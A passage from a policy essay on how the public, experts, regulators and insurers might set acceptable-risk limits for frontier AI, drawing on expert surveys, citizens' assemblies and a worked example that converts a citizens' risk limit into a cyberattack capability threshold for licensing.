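Probability neglect and the inconsistent answers to the Australian survey are reasons to distrust any number that the public gives in a poll. They matter less to the question of who should be in charge, because respondents don't need to judge small probabilities to answer it. In a Quinnipiac poll, 86% of Americans said that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards. Their answer gives their government a reason to take the decision away from the companies, but they did not say what the standards should be.

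## Procedures for setting the limit with public input

Experts on AI policy generally don't want companies or governments to set thresholds alone. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked 166 of them in the autumn of 2024 how far they agreed with 98 statements, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). These were the average answers on who should set thresholds:

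| Who should set thresholds | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Companies alone for now, governments later | −1.03 |
| Companies alone | −1.43 |

The statement that thresholds should be left to companies alone scored lowest in the survey. Respondents also agreed strongly (1.54) that conflicts of interest can influence the process.

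Respondents valued input from the public (0.66), but less than input from academics (1.43), civil society groups (1.28), companies (1.12) or the people most affected by the risks (1.04). An AI catastrophe would affect the whole public, so for that risk it makes little sense to rate affected people above the public. Some respondents worried that laypeople lack technical knowledge. The survey question covered both limits on computing power and how much risk people should bear. Lack of technical knowledge is a good reason to leave the limits on computing power to specialists, but a weaker reason to leave them the decision about risk.

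Respondents mildly supported using expert opinion (0.63), limits from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59) to justify a risk threshold. They were neutral (−0.02) on inferring a limit from revealed preferences, such as the risk people accept when they drive.

Schuett and colleagues report five differences between private-sector respondents and the others, none about who should set thresholds. Private-sector respondents agreed less that a company should notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold (0.50 versus 1.33). They were also neutral on deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds (−0.08), which the others supported (0.70). Without that step, a company could keep choosing its own capability thresholds regardless of how much risk the public said it would tolerate.

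Only about 25 of the 116 people who finished the questionnaire worked in the private sector, and few of those can have been executives at frontier companies. Most of the 379 people invited belonged to an expert network run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and almost a third of those who finished lived in the United States. Schuett and colleagues did not ask whether thresholds were a good idea, so the questionnaire may have led people to assume they were.

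Experts also want outsiders to check companies' work. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), they rated 27 safety measures, and third-party audits before release were among the three that stood out. But an auditor needs a limit to check a model against, and someone else has to set it.

### Five ways to decide

| Procedure | Who takes part | What information they get | What they decide | What is binding |
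|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator, after consultation | Officials, and anyone who sends in comments | Test results, expert advice and the comments | A limit and the tests for it | The regulator's rule |
| Stakeholder panel | Delegates of companies, governments, universities, charities and affected groups | Evidence that the delegates bring | A limit they can agree on | Nothing, unless a law or contract adopts the limit |
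| Mini-public | Dozens or hundreds of people chosen by lot | Briefings, and time to question experts | How much risk to accept, and for what benefits | Usually nothing, though a government can promise to adopt the result |
| Legislative vote or referendum | Elected representatives, or all voters | Hearings and debates, or a public campaign | Yes or no to a bill or a question | The law, or the result if the constitution makes it binding |
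| Liability with compulsory insurance | Legislators, insurers and courts | The company's safety record and past claims | The amount of cover, the premium and any damages | The duty to insure, and court judgments |

A regulator who consults the public may hear mostly from specialists. Alongside their expert survey, Schuett and colleagues ran an open consultation on the OECD's website, where anyone could answer six questions about thresholds. Forty-five people responded, at least three of whom had also taken part in the survey.

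A stakeholder panel brings in more kinds of expertise, but someone has to choose its members, and if it works by consensus, one company delegate can block a strict limit. Raman and colleagues recommend that a wide range of stakeholders deliberate on thresholds. They note that 27 countries and the EU announced in Seoul in 2024 that they would define thresholds for severe risks before the next summit, in France. Yet the EU's Code of Practice still leaves each company to define its own risk tiers. At a one-day stakeholder assembly in Edinburgh, 99 participants discussed AI skills, infrastructure, health data and democratic oversight. The resulting report supports a further citizens' assembly, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*.

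The organisers of a mini-public usually hold two lotteries. As *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) explains, they first invite a random sample of the population, then draw the members from those who accept. This gives seats to people who would never answer a consultation, though those invited can decline. Ireland has held mini-publics on abortion and same-sex marriage, and France one on climate change.

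Voters and legislators can pass a law setting a limit, but they usually have to accept or reject a text someone else has written. In a referendum on a 1% risk limit, a person who would accept at most 0.1% has no way to say so. A "no" vote from that person is counted the same as a "no" vote from someone who thinks 1% is too strict.

Liability sets a limit only indirectly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* recommends both liability and mandatory insurance, so that companies bear costs that now fall on the public. Suppose a law requires $100 billion of cover for a model that would earn its developer $500 million a year. If the insurer puts the yearly chance of a full claim at 0.1%, the cover costs at least $100 million and the release is still profitable. At 1%, the cover costs $1 billion and the company has to hold the model back or make it safer. The company breaks even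 at 0.5%, or at 5% if the law requires only $10 billion of cover. The amount of cover legislators require therefore determines how much risk companies can profitably take.

Insurers use millions of past claims to price cover for car crashes, but they have none for an AI catastrophe. They might refuse to cover one, in which case a law requiring insurance would amount to a ban.

### What happened when organisers asked the public

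OpenAI took part in one of the first large exercises, described in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023). The Project, an American non-profit, recruited 1,000 people to match the US population in age, gender, income and region. Over two weeks in June 2023, participants used a website to complete a sentence about what they wanted to ensure so that AI would be safe. They chose between two possible endings at a time and could also add their own. The endings that participants added took the top five places among the 136 in the final pool.

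The winning statement was that people should fully understand AI and not rely too heavily on what they don't understand. A call for sufficient regulation came second, and a proposal to get rid of regulations came last. When the organisers grouped the statements into 15 categories, oversight, understanding and governance ranked highest. Misuse came fourth, and the dangers of advanced AI, such as systems "taking over", came sixth.

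These rankings show people's priorities, not how much risk they would accept. The organisers also removed statements they could not act on. One of these, a participant's view that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI" at all, came close to saying that no AI risk is acceptable.

Six participants then met OpenAI staff at a roundtable. OpenAI had promised to consider the results and respond. In its response, it agreed that researchers should test more thoroughly for overreliance and listed work it was already doing, but it did not name any decision it had changed.

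Anthropic went further in an experiment with the same non-profit. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* reports that about 1,000 Americans helped to write principles for a chatbot in 2023. Anthropic trained a model on them, and in some areas its answers were less biased than those of the company's standard model. But a small internal team, with help from the model and a few outside experts, wrote the new constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026. Landemore, a political theorist who advised OpenAI on a similar programme, wants the company to open the next revision to the public.

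In Britain, the innovation charity Nesta came closer to asking what people would tolerate. In 2025 it held 36 workshops with 281 people, including users of social care, to judge two tools for public services, one that analyses responses to government consultations and one that reduces paperwork for social workers. Participants watched videos, talked to experts, weighed each tool's benefits against its risks and said which uses were acceptable. Nesta turned their views into a label that summarises the safeguards people want and the public's confidence in the tool.

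The developers of both tools accepted all the recommendations. This is the clearest case in any of these trials of public input changing what developers agreed to do. The modest stakes probably helped, since adding safeguards to a paperwork tool costs a developer far less than holding back a frontier model. Participants judged whether two particular tools were acceptable, but the label doesn't give the highest risk they would have accepted.

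The most thorough recent mini-public on AI met in French-speaking Switzerland over two weekends in November 2025. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses and 734 people answered a questionnaire. Of these, 177 were willing to attend for four days, about 2.5% of the people invited. The organisers drew 40 of them by a lottery weighted for age, sex, education and politics. The weighting corrected for the volunteers being more educated than the general public, but it could not bring in people who had no interest in AI.

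Members heard lectures on the history of AI, how it works and what resources it needs, and talked to two members of parliament about data security and regulation. They then chose five issues and wrote 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, an independent audit body, a levy on AI providers that cause lasting job losses, and a label for work made by humans. Although 63% of those who answered the questionnaire were worried that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable, none of the proposals covers how much of that risk Switzerland should accept. The proposals are advisory, and no authority had promised to adopt them.

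Members also asked the government for lasting funding for AI research at several institutions, including the university EPFL. EPFL's AI centre had organised the assembly, helped pay for it and supplied a main speaker. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and they may well have been right. But members can't easily notice what a briefing has left out, and by the end they saw AI more favourably. If an AI company had organised the same event, few outsiders would have trusted the result.

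Other groups have also chosen more practical subjects than a risk limit. According to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, 40 randomly chosen residents of Snohomish County, Washington, met over three weekends and approved 35 recommendations on how the county should use AI. A civil-society group deliberated for five weeks on the risks of AI, and its recommendations begin with the water and energy that data centres use (Peace Magazine, *Project Save the World's "AI Risk Inquiry" Final Recommendations*, 2026). In 2022, Meta gathered nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries to discuss harassment in virtual reality.

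The organisers of these exercises asked about priorities, principles and particular uses. None appears to have asked people for the highest probability of a defined catastrophe that they would accept. People tend to answer open questions about AI by talking about jobs, privacy or schools, so an organiser who wants a limit has to ask for one directly.

### How to measure "strong public buy-in"

One proposal would make public agreement a legal condition for developing superintelligence. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that also paid for Nesta's pilots, published the Statement on Superintelligence. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. It does not specify how large a majority would count as strong, or which public would have to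 agree.

Polls are the quickest way to measure public opinion. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 63% of Americans wanted a pause in AI development and data-centre construction to put safeguards in place. This suggests there is currently no strong public buy-in. But polls give only "broad indicators" of what the public thinks of a policy, as *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026) notes.

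The result would also depend heavily on how the question describes the risk. Many people might approve superintelligence "if scientists agree that it is safe", since they are being asked to assume there is no danger. Fewer would probably approve it if they read that scientists put the risk of extinction at 1%. Either poll could be presented as a measure of buy-in, but only the second would show anything about how much risk people accept.

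A referendum has more authority, but it can pass with yes votes from a minority of eligible voters. If turnout is 50% and 60% of those who vote say yes, only 30% of eligible voters have actively agreed.

A mini-public would be better informed than either, but a small one measures support poorly. Suppose 45% of a country would favour lifting the ban after careful study. If 40 people chosen perfectly at random studied the matter, there would still be about a 20% chance that a majority favoured lifting it. With 400 people, the chance falls to about 2%. An assembly the size of the Swiss one can produce good arguments and proposals, but its vote should not decide whether the public has agreed.

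Support in one country would also be weak evidence of support elsewhere. Suppose 80% of people in China and India wanted to lift the ban, but only 30% of people in the United States and the EU did. About 69% of their combined population would be in favour, even though Americans and Europeans had clearly refused.

A credible test might therefore require two-thirds support for a named project with a published range of risk estimates, both in each country that has a leading developer and in a sample of people from everywhere else. The organisers should repeat the test some months later, because an evening's discussion can change people's risk estimates, as Kestin and Soares found at Harvard. Governments would have to agree on these rules before anyone asked the public. Otherwise each side could pick the poll that suited it.

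### Independence, competence, speed and reach

| Procedure | Independence from companies | Competence | Speed | Reach across borders | Resistance to capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | High, if taxpayers fund it | Strong on technical questions | Months for a rule, weeks for a model | One country or bloc | Moderate, since officials rely on companies for information |
| Stakeholder panel | Limited, since companies have seats | Strong on technical questions | Months | Can be international | Low, since companies can afford the most delegates and staff |
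| Mini-public | High, if the organiser is independent | Strong on values, weak on technical questions | Months | Possible with a worldwide lottery | High for members, lower for those who brief them |
| Vote | High in principle | Uneven | Often a year or more | One country or bloc | Moderate, since companies can lobby and pay for campaigns |
| Liability and insurance | Fairly high | Good where there are past claims | Quick before a release, years for damages | Companies that do business in the country | Moderate, since companies can lobby for less cover |

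OpenAI, Anthropic and Google plan to fund their own body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which will coordinate tests before release and incident reporting. Austin writes that they modelled it on FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, oversees FINRA, but no agency would oversee the new authority. It could be competent and fast, but the companies would still set the limit. Altman recently said that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits, and Austin objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice.

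An outside limit could also help companies that want to slow down. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) compares the AI race to a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but each will run after a hare if he expects the others to leave. Likewise, a company might hold back if it could be sure that its rivals would too. Landemore and Tang argue that evaluators hired by a company to apply thresholds it wrote itself cannot give rivals that assurance. They propose a worldwide citizens' assembly independent of companies and governments.

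This argument depends on companies and governments preferring a shared slowdown to winning. A government that would rather win, whatever its rivals do, will not slow down even if it trusts them. Governments willing to slow down would still need inspectors as well as an assembly, because an assembly cannot inspect data centres.

A worldwide assembly would also be slow to organise. Landemore therefore proposes three stages. First, chatbots would ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and what it should never do, and produce a draft within months. Smaller groups would then improve the draft in live online discussions. Finally, national assemblies and referendums would feed into a global assembly that could approve or replace the draft. The first stage is technically possible. Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in one week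 in 2025.

But a survey of Claude users inside the chatbot would miss people who never use AI, and they would also die in a catastrophe. The companies would also own the systems used to ask the questions and summarise the answers. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist*, which compared 25 models with surveys from 88 countries and found that the models often expressed more extreme values than the average person and reduced the diversity of moral views. A summary by such a model might turn 10,000 different limits into one that few people chose. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) favours using AI to support discussion but not to make decisions, and it concedes that the tools have worked only in carefully designed settings.

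A company could also give citizens from around the world a role in its governance. Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas proposed a worldwide citizens' assembly to replace OpenAI's appointed board members or sit alongside them, according to Democracy Without Borders. Since OpenAI's board can reverse a decision to release a model, the assembly might be able to stop a release worldwide. It would have no power over Google or a Chinese developer, though, and OpenAI would probably have to agree to the arrangement. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI instead wants citizen deliberation to become a regular part of international AI governance.

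No single procedure meets every criterion, but the work can be divided among different bodies. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) argues that assemblies are well suited to deciding how much risk a society should bear, and to reviewing afterwards whether officials acted properly. They are poorly suited to finding out why a model has failed, which requires speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes secret information. An assembly can decide in advance what officials may do in an emergency. This division also solves much of the speed problem, because the assembly sets a limit once and a regulator applies it to each new model.

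### From a citizens' limit to a licence

Suppose a country wants to limit the risk of a cyberattack on its power grid that kills at least 1,000 people. Parliament passes a law under which a mini-public will propose a limit. Parliament must then adopt the limit or publish its reasons for refusing.

**The mini-public sets the limit.** A public body that has no role in promoting AI chooses 400 people by lot, and they meet for six weekends. They hear from engineers, AI developers, people who want AI development to stop, and patients who hope for new medicines. The organisers express each probability in several ways, so that a 0.1% yearly risk also appears as one such attack every 1,000 years on average. Members then state the highest yearly risk they would accept in return for the benefits of AI:

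| Highest yearly risk a member would accept | Share of members |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 25% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 25% |

The law requires at least three-quarters of the members to find the limit acceptable. A limit of one in 100 a year would satisfy only a quarter of them, and one in 1,000 satisfies exactly three-quarters, so the limit is one in 1,000, or 0.1% a year. If the law had required everyone's agreement, the limit would have been 100 times stricter, so Parliament's choice of voting rule affects the limit as much as anything the members hear.

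**Experts turn the limit into a capability threshold.** They estimate that 20 groups a year try such an attack. Without AI, each group has a 1% chance of breaking into the grid's control network and, once inside, a 1% chance of causing a blackout that lasts several days. Such a blackout has a 10% chance of killing 1,000 people. Each attempt therefore has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing that many, and the yearly risk from all 20 groups is about 0.02%.

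The experts aim for a total of 0.06%, to leave a margin for error below the limit. This allows a group's chance of success to triple. AI does not make a blackout deadlier, so the increase has to come from the first two steps. If a model helps equally with both, the chance of completing each can rise from 1% to at most about 1.7%. Testers can measure this by letting the model attack copies of the control network. A model that does better than 1.7% has crossed the threshold, and its developer must add safeguards before release.

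Suppose a new model raises the chance of completing each of these steps to 10%. Without safeguards, the yearly risk would rise to about 2%, or 20 times the limit. If safeguards deny the model's help to 98% of the groups, the risk falls to just under 0.06%, which is below the limit. Used this way, the public's limit is a pass mark of the kind that Stelling and colleagues could not find in any company's framework.

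**A regulator enforces the limit.** The developer submits its test results, and an accredited auditor repeats the tests and tries to get past the safeguards. Respondents to the survey by Schuett and colleagues favoured accredited third parties for such checks (1.28). If the safeguards stop only 90% of attackers, the regulator refuses a licence. If they pass but criminals later find a way around them, the regulator can suspend the licence. It can also require cheap improvements from a company that has already passed, as under ALARP.

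The experts' margin for error is also a choice about risk. If 33 groups tried to attack instead of 20, the risk would reach the limit, and with 60 groups it would be almost twice the limit. A wider margin would protect more people but hold back more models. Experts should not make that choice alone, so the members could say how certain the regulator must be that the risk is below the limit. The members could also meet again once the experts had worked out which models the limit would block. A member who chose one in 100,000 might accept a higher risk after learning that the limit would block a useful medical model, or might keep the original figure. A year later, some members could return to review whether the regulator had kept to the limit.

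The calculation works because experts can list the steps of an attack and test a model on most of them. They can't do this for a loss of control over AI, because nobody knows the steps or how often they would succeed. Members could still set a limit of, say, one in a million a year, but the regulator would have no reliable estimate to compare with it. Members would then need to decide whether a company may release a model when nobody can show that the risk is below the limit.
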